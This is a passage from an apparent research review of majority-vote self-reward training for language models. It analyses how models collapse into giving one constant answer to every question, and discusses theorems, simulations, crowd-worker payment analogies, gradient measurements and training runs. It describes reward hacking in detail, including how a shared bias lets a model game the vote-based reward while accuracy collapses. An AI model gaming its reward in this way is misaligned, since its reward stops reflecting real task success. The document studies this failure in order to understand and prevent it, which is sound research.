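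The proof tracks ε, the total probability of all answers other than the majority answer. Each update moves the model a fraction η of the way to the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Once ε is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), so it shrinks geometrically. The theorem gives the factor as e^(−1/β), which is correct only if η = 1, so that each update goes all the way. With β = 0.001, the model's answers would then become unanimous in a single step. The proof also requires η to stay above a fixed positive minimum. The second assumption as worded doesn't guarantee this, because the majority answer's probability can rise at every step and still level off at 0.7.

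In another simplification, He and colleagues penalize drift from the current model at each step, whereas the objective they start from penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. With a fixed reference, the probability would stop at p*, short of 1. At the coefficients in these runs, p* is so close to 1 that the difference hardly matters.

He and colleagues checked the theorem on four problems from MATH-500, training on each one alone for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7 percent at the first step to 39.4 percent at step 10, 91.1 percent at step 20 and 99.8 percent at the end. The share finished above 98 percent on all four problems, and the majority answer never changed.

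### Where the theorem and the recorded runs disagree

The theorem predicts that a model will learn to always give its initial majority answer to each question. If the original model mostly answered 8 to one question and 4046 to another, it would end by always answering 8 to the first and 4046 to the second. Its final accuracy would equal that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single rollout. Under these assumptions, accuracy would improve modestly and then level off.

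The run that Ye and colleagues recorded ended very differently, with the answer 1 in nearly every response to every question. If the majorities had been stable, 1 would also have been the most common answer to nearly every question at the start. But the model's initial accuracy was 44.0 percent, and 1 is the correct answer to only about 2.4 percent of the questions. To win nearly every vote, 1 would have needed at least as many rollouts as the correct answer on nearly every question, and so about 44 percent of all the model's answers. A model that was right so often is very unlikely to have given 1 that much, so the majority must have changed on many questions.

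Majority answers can also become more accurate during training. In the TTRL run mentioned earlier, the trained model was over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. If the majority answers had stayed the same, the trained model could at best have matched that vote.

The argument for the first assumption is flawed. He et al. reason that a majority answer's probability only rises, so no other answer can overtake it. This holds if only the votes on a question influence its answers, as was the case when the researchers trained on one problem at a time. In ordinary training, all questions share the same parameters, so an update that makes the answer 1 more likely on some questions can also make it more likely on others where it has never won a vote.

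A few changed rollouts can reverse the majority. Suppose nine of 16 rollouts give the correct answer and seven answer 1. The correct rollouts have an advantage of +0.44 and the others −0.56, so training on this question favors the correct answer. If updates on other questions cause two of the correct rollouts to switch to 1, the rollouts that answer 1 now have an advantage of +0.44 and the correct ones −0.56. From then on, training on this question reinforces the shift toward 1 that it had previously counteracted.

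Results with different amounts of training data fit this explanation. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. With 32 questions, the model's answers to each question quickly became nearly unanimous and its true reward stayed high, much as the theorem predicts. With 512 or more questions, the majority-vote reward rose while accuracy fell. The theorem seems to describe training on a few questions fairly well, but the recorded cases of models giving the same answer to every question come from much larger training sets.

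### The same flaw in payments to crowd workers

Economists and computer scientists encountered this problem before anyone trained language models on their own votes. Peer prediction is the study of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check directly. One obvious method is to pay workers when their answers agree. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, describe how this can fail when workers screen images for objectionable content. If every worker declares every image clean without looking, their answers all agree.

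Earlier payment schemes had the same weakness. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite work showing that in some of them, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no worker gains by changing strategy alone. At least one of these strategies pays more than honest reporting. In another scheme, always giving the same report earns the highest possible payment.

Their solution relies on workers judging many items. A worker earns a reward for agreeing with a colleague on the same item, minus the agreement expected from the two workers' reports on other items. Suppose half of the images are clean and a careful worker is right 80 percent of the time. Two careful workers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

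| What both workers do | Agreement on the same image | Agreement expected from other images | Payment after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look carefully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always report "clean" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Workers paid only for agreement do best by always reporting "clean", even if they don't mind the effort of checking, because honest judgments sometimes differ. After the subtraction, always reporting "clean" earns nothing and careful work earns the most. The majority-vote reward also depends only on agreement, so a model loses reward when it tries to solve a hard question and its answers vary.

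For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium under their scheme, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Later work includes *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, by Shnayder and colleagues (2016), and *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016).

A similar subtraction would be easy to define for rollouts. Each rollout could earn 1 for matching another rollout for the same question and lose 1 for matching a rollout for a different question. A model that always answers "1" would then get 1 − 1 = 0, while a model that was unanimous on each question but gave a different answer to each one would get 1 − 0 = 1. Some correct answers recur across questions, so even a perfect model would average slightly less than 1.

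The subtraction removes only part of the symmetry in the majority-vote reward. Swapping each question's correct answer with 1 now lowers the score, because it makes the answers to different questions match. Adding one to every correct answer creates no new matches, so a model that was always off by one would still score as high as a perfect model. A model that boxed the first number in each question without solving it could also score as high, provided those numbers varied.

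The proofs for crowd workers do not carry over directly to rollouts either. They concern separate people who each choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly, and they assume that a worker who tries is right at least half the time. Rollouts all come from one model, which is often right much less than half the time on hard questions.

Dasgupta and Ghosh have a stronger result for cases where some outside information is available. If each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, then careful, honest reporting by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium. This holds even if the people running the scheme don't know who the trusted workers are. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to mix in some answers from a source other than the model.

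## Models of the learning process: why every question ends with one answer

The majority-vote reward is the same for a model that is always right and one that always answers 1, so something in the learning process must favor the constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggested that models settle on a constant answer when it is easier to learn than the task, but they did not test this.

The suggestion is plausible, since solving DAPO requires thousands of different answers, while always writing 1 requires a single habit. But a model could also become unanimous on each question separately by always giving the answer it already favored there. That looks easy to learn too, and the convergence proofs predict it. An explanation therefore has to show why a model would learn one answer for all questions rather than a separate answer for each.

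### A bias toward one answer

Ye and colleagues give a formal argument based on shared parameters. In their model, the score of answer k on question x is

score = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ,

where h(x) is the network's internal state just before it writes the answer. This state differs between questions, but the bias bₖ is the same for all of them. When k wins a vote, the update raises bₖ, which makes k more likely on every question and so helps it win more votes. Once every rollout ends in k, all the advantages are zero, and the penalty on any later dissenting rollout keeps the model there. *JURY-RL* (2026) makes a similar argument for a single question.

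A bias at the answer position would explain why some models kept reasoning correctly and changed only the last line. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another case, in which a model trained with majority voting worked through the steps correctly and then boxed 0. The bias would not explain the random words in the SRT run.

The argument shows that a constant answer can sustain itself once it dominates, but not that training will lead to one. If 8 wins on one question and 4046 on another, the biases toward both answers rise and neither gains much on the other. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but different answers to different questions, also has zero advantages everywhere, so it is just as stable. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that one answer already wins more often than the rest. The number of questions also plays no part in the proof, although He and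 colleagues found that training was stable on small sets and failed on large ones.

### A model with two answers

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a single-author preprint, addresses both gaps with a model simple enough to solve. Every question has two possible answers, + and −. A number z, called the logit, sets the probability of answering +:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 means an even split, 0.5 means 62 percent for +, and negative values favor −. Each vote uses three rollouts. The average change in z from one vote, apart from the step size, is the drift:

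F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is the difference between the two answers' probabilities of winning the vote. A rollout that answers + wins unless both of the others answer −, so it wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A rollout that answers − wins with probability 1 − p². The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the probability responds to a change in the logit. The formula for F assumes the simplest algorithm, which uses the reward as the advantage. Subtracting the group average multiplies F by 2/3, and GRPO multiplies it by √2, but neither changes the shape of the curve.

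The drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training on one question alone therefore moves the model toward whichever answer it already gives more often, as in the proof by Zhang and colleagues. The drift is strongest at a logit of about 1.32, where p is 79 percent and F is 0.096. Beyond that it weakens, because the rollouts already agree most of the time.

Ding then connects N questions through one shared parameter. The logit of question i is

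zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is shared by all questions, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. In a language model, v would represent anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. An update that changes a question's own parameter by g also changes v by λg, which moves every other question's logit by λ²g. With λ = 0.1, training on one question moves each of the other logits about 1 percent as far as its own. This value is only an illustration, since nobody has measured λ in a language model.

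### When a shared push grows

Suppose the model leans toward + by some amount a on half the questions and equally toward − on the other half. The two halves' pushes on v cancel, so the model becomes more confident in the answer it already favors on each question. But votes depend on random samples, so v will sometimes move a little toward + by chance. The table shows what happens after such a move adds 0.1 to every logit, both when the model is still undecided and when it is confident.

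| Lean before the push | Drift of the + questions | Drift of the − questions | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.067 | −0.047 | +0.010 |
| 2.0 | +0.076 | −0.084 | −0.004 |

In the undecided group, the push strengthens the drift of questions that lean toward + and weakens the drift of those that lean toward −. The average drift is then positive, so v moves further toward +. In the confident group, the questions that lean toward + are past the peak of the drift curve, and the model has little left to learn from them. The questions that lean toward − have been moved back toward the peak, where their drift toward − is stronger. As a result, the push shrinks. The boundary between the two cases is the peak, at ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32.

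### The race between separate and shared learning

Questions do not stay undecided, because each one keeps sharpening toward its own answer. The result depends on whether the shared push grows large enough before they leave the unstable range. Averaged over the sampling noise, the logits change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions),

where η is the step size and t counts updates. Each question gets only 1/N of the training, so its separate learning slows down as N increases. The shared parameter receives a contribution from whichever questions are in the batch, so the second term doesn't slow down.

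For the balanced population, the lean grows at the rate (η/N)F(a) and a small shared push w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of the drift curve. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the calculation. Integrating up to the edge of the unstable range then gives

ln(growth of w) = λ²N ln[F\*/F(a)],

where F\* is the peak drift of 0.096 and a is now the starting lean. If random sampling starts the push at size δ, the questions in the minority change sides once the growth is roughly 1/δ. This gives a critical number of questions:

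N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)]).

With a starting lean of 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and ln[F\*/F(a)] is about 0.51. In Ding's simulations, the threshold is a logarithmic growth of about 2.6, or roughly 13-fold. The critical number of questions is therefore 2.6/(0.51λ²), or about 5.1/λ², which is roughly 500 for λ = 0.1. The next table gives the predicted growth for several training sets at that λ.

| Questions | Growth of a small shared push |
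|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7-fold |
| 250 | 3.6-fold |
| 500 | 13-fold |
| 1,000 | 170-fold |

The formula stops applying once the push is large, so the last figure shows only that the push is far larger than necessary. Adding questions keeps the questions undecided for longer, which gives the shared push more time to grow but doesn't make it grow faster.

This is a more precise version of the simplicity conjecture. A constant answer is easier to learn in the sense that every question trains the same parameter, whereas each separate answer depends on the few updates from its own question.

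### What the simulations confirm

Ding simulated the model with real sampling, voting and small batches. The initial majorities were correct on 80 percent of the questions and split evenly between + and −, so only sampling noise could favor one answer. Ding counted a run as collapsed if at least three quarters of the questions ended with the same answer. This definition measures the exploit, not just a fall in accuracy.

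With λ = 0.1 and a starting lean of 0.5, the fitted critical number of questions was 536. In runs well above this number, the self-reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent. At 584 questions, runs with identical settings ended differently by chance, and the outcome was determined within about 100 passes through the questions. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted dependence on 1/λ². When every question started with a lean of 1.4 or more, no question's lean reversed, even with ten times as much training.

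Two of the variations bring the model closer to language-model training, which typically uses more than three rollouts and an optimizer from the Adam family. With GRPO, going from 3 to 16 rollouts raised the critical number from about 550 to about 1,560. Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter, made the model about nine times as tolerant as it was with plain gradient descent. An estimate of 500 questions at λ = 0.1 would therefore be too low for most of the recorded runs, even if their λ were 0.1.

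The theory does fit the otherwise puzzling fact that the SRT model in those runs had seen most of its questions only once when it began answering 1 to everything. In Ding's model, training on a question once barely changes that question's own parameters but still adds to v, so a constant answer can develop without repeated questions.

The theory is less informative about which answer wins. In the simulations the choice between + and − is random, so repeated runs of a language model should sometimes settle on different constants. The recorded cases all ended at 1 or 0, which suggests that an initial preference matters more than chance. Ding's model allows for this, because any initial imbalance acts as a larger starting push. But the model assumes evenly spread preferences, and the simulations cover at most six possible answers, while a set of competition problems has thousands.

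### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The model takes six digits as input and outputs whether the sum of the first three exceeds the sum of the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with correct answers, which brought its accuracy to between 82 and 92 percent. Ding then switched to majority voting with three rollouts per question, on sets of 16 to 2,048 questions.

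Ding removed the shared direction in one version of the network by processing each input twice, once as given and once with its two halves swapped, and using the difference between the two results as the logit. Any change that shifts all results equally cancels out. In some runs, Ding restored the shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to the logit. The table combines the 924 runs, in which the strong bias affected other questions at least as much as an update affected its own question.

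| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Shared direction restored weakly | 132 of 168 |
| Shared direction restored strongly | 335 of 336 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network's design rules out a constant answer to every possible input. Swapping the halves of an input always reverses the network's answer, so it cannot answer + to both a question and its swapped version. The runs with the restored bias are stronger evidence. They use the same network and the same starting abilities, and the bias only makes a constant answer possible. Training produced a constant answer in almost every run, although it received no more reward than unanimous answers that differed between questions.

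The unmodified network behaved much like the simulations. At the normal sampling temperature, none of six runs of its less accurate version collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the temperature, which makes the answers more random, led to more collapses.

### Where the predictions fail

The theory did much worse at predicting which particular networks would collapse. Ding measured the shared coupling and the confidence of each network before the majority-vote training, then used these values in the simulation to predict the outcome. The predictions were right for 71 percent of the 154 combinations of network, settings and training set, which is slightly less accurate than always predicting a collapse (73 percent).

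The predictions were better at ranking the runs by risk than at estimating how often they would collapse. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that did not, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87 percent of the time. But the average predicted risk was 46 percent, while 71 percent of the runs collapsed. For one unmodified network, the formula predicted almost no growth of the shared push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

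Part of the error comes from treating the coupling as fixed. Besides the shared push, the theory includes a protective coupling, which makes the network more confident in its existing answers to other questions as it becomes more confident on one. If the protective coupling is strong enough relative to the shared push, the network doesn't collapse, however many questions it trains on. In one of the modified networks, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the training set, while the shared coupling only halved. A measurement taken before training would not have shown these changes. But the couplings in the unmodified networks changed much less, and Ding has no confirmed explanation for the errors there.

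The causal result still holds despite these failures, because restoring the shared direction did bring back the collapse. But the failures mean that researchers cannot yet use the formula for N_c to predict how many questions a real model can safely train on.

### Rewarding different answers to different questions

An obvious way to keep all questions from drifting toward one answer is to reward variety across the batch. Ding added a bonus of β times the entropy of the pooled answers, which is highest when half of the answers are + and half are −. The bonus exerts no force while the answers are balanced, so it should not stop individual questions from becoming confident. The theory predicts that any β above one half will prevent the shared push from growing.

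In the simulations, no run with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more collapsed on up to 8,192 questions, and accuracy stayed at 78 percent when the starting lean was 0.5. The bonus also worked as the theory predicted in the Transformer, where seven of eight runs collapsed without it, two of eight with a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 with weights of 0.5 or more. But the Transformer's accuracy still fell to about 50 percent.

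The networks with the bonus gave confident, balanced answers that were almost unrelated to the sums. Their answers matched no simple feature of the input more than 58 percent of the time. Ding attributes this to other shared directions in the network, which push some questions toward + and others toward −. Such a direction can grow just as the uniform one does while keeping the answers balanced, and the strongest of them dominates once the bonus has suppressed the uniform one.

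The payment rule for crowd workers has the same gap, since it would still reward a model that always boxed the first number in the question. Ding's result shows that training can produce such an arbitrary answering rule, so a low top-answer share is not enough to show that a model has avoided collapse.

### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied shared learning without voting. They trained a small Transformer on 64 multiplication prompts, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with 100 possible responses, "00" to "99". This setup is small enough to calculate the probability of every response at every step. They deliberately made the verifier, the program that gives the reward, accept one particular wrong response to each prompt as well as the correct product.

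The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong response that the verifier accepted, from a different one for each prompt to a single one for all 64. The verifier made the same number of errors in every case. Before reinforcement learning, the correct answer had an average probability of 44 percent. On average across the prompts, the accepted wrong responses made up 12.8 percent of the rewarded probability.

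| Training setup | Wrong share of rewarded responses, one prompt per wrong response | The same, all 64 prompts sharing one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.3 | 5.1% | 100% |

The case with one shared wrong response closely matches the original puzzle and is the closest thing to a direct test of the simplicity conjecture. The correct product and the wrong response earned the same reward on every prompt. The correct product started out far more likely on average, although the model almost never solved some prompts. Under plain gradient descent, the wrong response still took over completely and accuracy fell to zero. With Adam at the lower learning rate, accuracy instead rose to an average of 84 percent, although the ten runs varied widely. At three times that learning rate, all ten runs amplified the wrong response.

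Li and colleagues checked that sharing the network was responsible by giving each prompt its own copy. The number of prompts with the same accepted wrong response then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 prompts had the same one, the separate copies reached 96 percent accuracy.

Sharing can also suppress a wrong answer, because each prompt where the verifier rejects it lowers its probability. Suppose the average reward is 0.6 and the model is equally likely to give the wrong response on any prompt. The response's advantage is +0.4 on prompts where the verifier accepts it and −0.6 on the rest. If the verifier accepts it on 16 of the 64 prompts, the total is 16 × 0.4 − 48 × 0.6 = −22.4, so training makes it rarer. If the verifier accepts it on 48, the total is +9.6, and training makes it more common. In general, a response becomes more common if the verifier accepts an expected share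 of its occurrences that is larger than the average reward.

This rule covers only the effects that rollouts with the same response have on one another. Li and colleagues found that the effects it leaves out are about as large. The rule gives the direction of the effects it covers, and Li and colleagues do not use it to predict exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

### From a flawed verifier to a vote

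A majority vote acts as a verifier that accepts the constant answer on exactly the questions where it wins. Li and colleagues did not study voting, but their rule can be applied to it. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions with an average reward of 0.6. The answer 1 wins on 24 of them, with 60 percent of the rollouts, and appears in 2 percent of the rollouts on the other 976. Only about 42 percent of the rollouts ending in 1 are on questions where it wins. This is below the average reward of 0.6, so the combined update makes 1 rarer.

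Now suppose that 1 wins the vote on 200 questions, with the same 60 percent of the rollouts, and appears in 5 percent of the rollouts on the rest. About 75 percent of the rollouts ending in 1 now match the winning answer, which is more than the average reward, so training pushes the model toward 1 instead of away from it. Each additional question that 1 wins strengthens this push.

Under a majority vote, the set of questions that reward the answer 1 grows as 1 becomes more common. This second stage would not develop the same way with an answer key, because 1 would be correct on the same 24 questions throughout training, and the threshold for amplifying it would rise as the model improved and earned a higher average reward.

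The calculation suggests that sharing hinders the exploit at first and helps it later. It also suggests that models with little initial agreement are more vulnerable, because their low average reward sets a lower threshold. Ding reaches a similar conclusion about undecided questions in a different way. It is unclear what pushes a real model over the threshold. Chance could be enough in Ding's simulations, but a language model might also start with a preference for 1.

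The comparison has limits. Li and colleagues' verifier always rewarded the correct answer, but a majority vote penalizes it whenever another answer wins. They also planted the wrong responses in the model beforehand, and each was a single fixed string, whereas a language model reaches its answer through a long response. Both effects could be present in a language model, but their strengths could be very different.

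### What gradients in language models show

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured how training on some questions affects others in real language models. In the Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 0.4 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch caused nearly all of the change. This supports the premise that learning is heavily shared across questions, but it does not measure λ, which covers only changes that move all answers the same way.

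Early in training, the sharing mostly helped. On 76 of the first 256 questions given to Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote picked a wrong answer even though some rollouts were correct. The update still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of these 76, because the effects of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong pseudo-label. The vote's errors pointed in unrelated directions on different questions and largely canceled. They were no more aligned with one another than updates from a random reward, both at the start and after 20 steps.

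This is compatible with Ding's theory, in which the pushes from different questions also cancel at first. The theory predicts that a small common component will then grow, and the paper shows a slight sign of one. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from successive steps added up a little faster than unrelated errors would, though they still shared much less direction than the updates from true answers did. After step 15 the model's outputs became much more random, and the analysis does not cover what happened next.

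These measurements therefore end before the period that would test the theory. Tracking the same quantities until a model gives one answer to every question would show whether a common push grows beforehand, and whether it favors the answer the model ends up giving. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and considers measuring the couplings in a small one the most important next step.

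## Training curves: how soon the exploit appears and which runs escape it

If training increasingly pushes a model toward the same answer for every question, the training curves should show when that answer takes over. The key moments are when accuracy on separate test questions peaks and begins to fall, when the self-reward jumps toward its maximum, and when the top-answer share approaches 100 percent. Most papers plot only accuracy and self-reward, which show when a collapse occurs. Ye and colleagues also plotted the top-answer share, which shows when the exploit appears.

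### Three moments in the DAPO run

Throughout training, Shafayat and colleagues tested their model on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC (American Mathematics Competitions). In the SRT run on DAPO, accuracy peaked between about 400 and 600 steps. It peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the peak reflects a change in the model and not a quirk of one test. A comparison run trained with true answers kept improving slowly past this point.

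By the peak, the model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 questions, or about 40% to 55% of one pass through DAPO. At 32 rollouts per question, that is about 205,000 to 307,000 rollouts.

The second moment, the jump in self-reward, followed closely. Shafayat and colleagues say it coincided with the fall in accuracy but give no step number. The third moment, when the constant answer took over, is harder to date because the only published responses from the collapsed model come from step 1,200. It could have happened at any time in the 600 to 800 steps after the peak, during which the model trained on another 9,600 to 12,800 questions.

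One pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps, so the model was still seeing new questions at every step when its reward jumped and its accuracy began to fall. To earn a high reward, it needed a habit that made its answers agree even on questions it had never seen. Better reasoning would have done this, but it would also have raised accuracy. A constant answer would work, as would an arbitrary rule such as boxing the first number in the question. The curves alone aren't enough to tell which of these two the model learned.

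### Steps, questions and rollouts

Onset times from different papers are hard to compare because a step is not a fixed amount of training. One step used 512 rollouts in the SRT run and 4,096 in the main run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (16 for each of 256 questions). The number of rollouts measures how much compute was used, and the number of questions measures how varied the training was. The number of steps is the best guide to how far the parameters can have moved, at least with optimizers such as AdamW (used by Shafayat and colleagues), which keep updates roughly the same size.

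The table lists the main runs. A dash in the last column means that the run did not collapse.

| Run | Training questions | Questions per step | Course of the run | Evidence of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, 17,398 | 16 | Accuracy peaks at 400–600 steps, then collapses | Three responses from step 1,200 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO, 17,398 | 16 | Accuracy collapses | None |
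| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 12,000 | 16 | Accuracy collapses after more than 1,500 steps, according to the main text | None |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 1983–2023, 919 | 16 | Gains last for about 570 steps | – |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO subsets, 512 or more | Not listed | Accuracy falls within 600 steps | None |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO subsets, 128 or fewer | Not listed | Stable for 600 steps | – |
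| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Science, 1,024 | 64 | Collapsed by step 846 | Two responses |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH, 7,500 | 128 | Accuracy falls from 44.0 to 2.4 percent | Answer counts at every step |

In three of the six collapses, there is direct evidence that the model gave a constant answer. For the other three, the published curves show only falling accuracy and rising self-reward, so the model's answers could have gone wrong in another way. The run with answer counts best shows how fast the last stage can be. The most common answer's share of all answers approached 100 percent over the final 50 steps, which cover 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set.

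Zhang and colleagues also report that performance collapses during training with plain majority voting. An accuracy curve doesn't show whether the model reached a wrong consensus on each question, as in their proof, or output 0 for everything, as in their introductory example.

### Difficulty and the length of the run

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that models collapse sooner on harder questions, where they more easily stop solving the task and just answer consistently. Their main evidence is the contrast between DAPO and the easier MATH set, where they report that the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data. That is at least 24,000 questions and 768,000 rollouts, or 2.5 to 3.75 times as much training as the model had received at its peak on DAPO.

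The evidence for collapse is weaker on MATH than on DAPO. The main text cites an appendix for details, but according to its caption, the plot there shows only gains on all four test sets, similar to those from true answers. The plot may show a shorter run than the text describes. If the MATH run did not collapse at all, the contrast with DAPO would be even larger, but the figure of two passes would be unsupported.

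Results from a second model support the idea that the choice of questions affects whether training collapses. Qwen3-14B-Base, which has twice as many parameters and different pretraining, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. Its results on the old AIME problems were mixed. When the researchers trained both models on only the easiest third of DAPO, neither collapsed within the same computing budget.

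Ding's two-answer model offers an explanation. Undecided questions amplify a shared push, which has less effect where the trained model is already confident, and harder sets contain more undecided questions. But DAPO and MATH also differ in other ways, including the source and number of their problems, so the comparison cannot isolate difficulty as the cause.

The run on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 was too short to show that the model had escaped the exploit, though it appears to be the clearest success. The model saw each question ten times without collapsing, and its accuracy was similar to or better than with training on true answers. But the set has only 919 problems, so ten passes amount to 9,190 questions, or about 574 steps. Accuracy on DAPO was still at its peak in that range, so the DAPO run would also have looked like a success if it had stopped there.

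### How many questions a model can safely train on

He et al. varied the size of the training set from 32 to about 16,000 problems, using the DAPO subsets described earlier. They ran the smaller sets with three random seeds. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

The results fit the explanation that Shafayat and colleagues had proposed. On a small set, the rollouts soon agree on every question and the model stops learning. On a large set, the rollouts still disagree on some questions, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. The larger sets did not fail because of extra updates, since every run lasted 600 steps, or because of repetition, since the smallest sets repeated their questions most.

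For this model and these questions, the boundary lies somewhere between 128 and 512 problems. That range includes the critical size of about 500 in Ding's worked example, but Ding's figure depends on an assumed coupling, so the match is not confirmation. Other models have trained on sets of similar size without collapsing. Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 questions of MATH-500. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites their paper as reporting that the accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. The same model also trained on the 919 AIME problems for 574 steps without collapsing.

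A small training set does not always prevent the exploit either. The model in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* trained on only 64 questions and still came to favor one letter. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference. With ten letters to choose from, each letter would win the vote on about six of the 64 questions even if the model had no preference. In open-ended mathematics, the answer 1 may start out ahead on only a few questions in a hundred, so it would have to spread further to become the answer to every question. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving one model the same questions in both formats.

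### Test-time training on 30 questions

Test-time training usually involves small sets because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it settled on one response to each of nearly all 30 questions and stayed accurate. They say their reward favors exactly this behavior, which also occurred in the DAPO collapse.

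AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one number can be correct on only a few of 30 questions. A model that gave the same answer to all of them would score close to zero, so the high accuracy rules out the exploit.

In a stricter test, Shafayat and colleagues compared a majority vote among 32 responses from the trained model with the same vote from the original model. Training improved the vote only modestly, though the improvement was larger on larger test sets. On a small set, therefore, most of the benefit comes from making single responses as reliable as the original model's vote, which is roughly what He and colleagues' convergence theorem predicts.

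He et al. report that training on small sets avoids collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences are wrong. The model would have little accuracy to lose on those questions, so the result is more informative about how the training affects other questions. Reinforcing many wrong answers apparently doesn't have to damage a model's general reasoning, which suggests that wrong pseudo-labels alone are not enough to cause the exploit.

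### Tuning and the Model Collapse Step

Tuning the training settings did not prevent collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, which covered the majority vote and four other self-rewards. Even the most stable runs had collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. The researchers conclude that the timing depends on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness, which they call the model prior, and not on engineering choices.

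Not all of these runs are evidence about constant answers, because the other four rewards involve no vote and can fail in their own ways. For example, one of the confidence-based rewards in the paper's survey is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.37 and a response of ten tokens gets 0.90. A model can therefore increase this reward by writing shorter responses, whatever its answers are. Accuracy rises and then falls with all the rewards, but what the model writes after the fall may differ between them.

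He et al. also propose using the Model Collapse Step, the point in training at which a model collapses under self-reward, to predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. When a model collapses later, its confidence is a better guide to correctness, so training with true answers improves it more. They report that the indicator predicts these gains accurately without requiring the full training runs.

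The indicator is useful only for comparing models under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on DAPO but not in the shorter run on old AIME problems, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed with 512 DAPO problems but not with 128. The same model can therefore collapse at very different steps, or not at all, depending on the training set. This also qualifies the conclusion about engineering choices, because the number and difficulty of the questions are such choices. The result makes more sense if the prior describes a model and a set of questions together, not the model alone.

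### Why the vote can track true answers

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* presents the best evidence that majority-vote training can work as intended. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, once with rewards based on the true answers and once with rewards based on the majority vote. Both runs used the same questions at every step, and neither had a penalty for drift. The researchers then compared the directions in which the two rewards would change the model's parameters.

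Two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions, so perfect agreement between voted and true updates would be too strict a standard. The researchers split the questions into halves and calculated the cosine between the updates from each half, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In five Qwen and Llama models, two updates from true answers had cosines of 0.37 to 0.84, and replacing one of them with an update from the vote gave nearly the same values. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the estimated cosine between the voted and true updates was between 0.997 and 1.013, with 1 inside every 95 percent interval. The estimate can exceed 1 because of sampling error.

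The explanation depends on how errors add up. If B vectors have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, the length of their sum is

s × √(B × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]).

Suppose 200 questions each contribute a useful update of length 1, with a pairwise alignment of 0.02. Their sum has a length of about 32. Wrong votes on 60 questions add errors of length 1. If these errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of 7.7, about a quarter of the useful part. If the same 60 errors have a pairwise alignment of 0.3, their sum has a length of 33, slightly more than the useful part.

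The measured values were close to the harmless case. At the start of training, alignment was 0.022 for updates from true answers on questions where the vote was right, and at most 0.0004 for the vote's errors.

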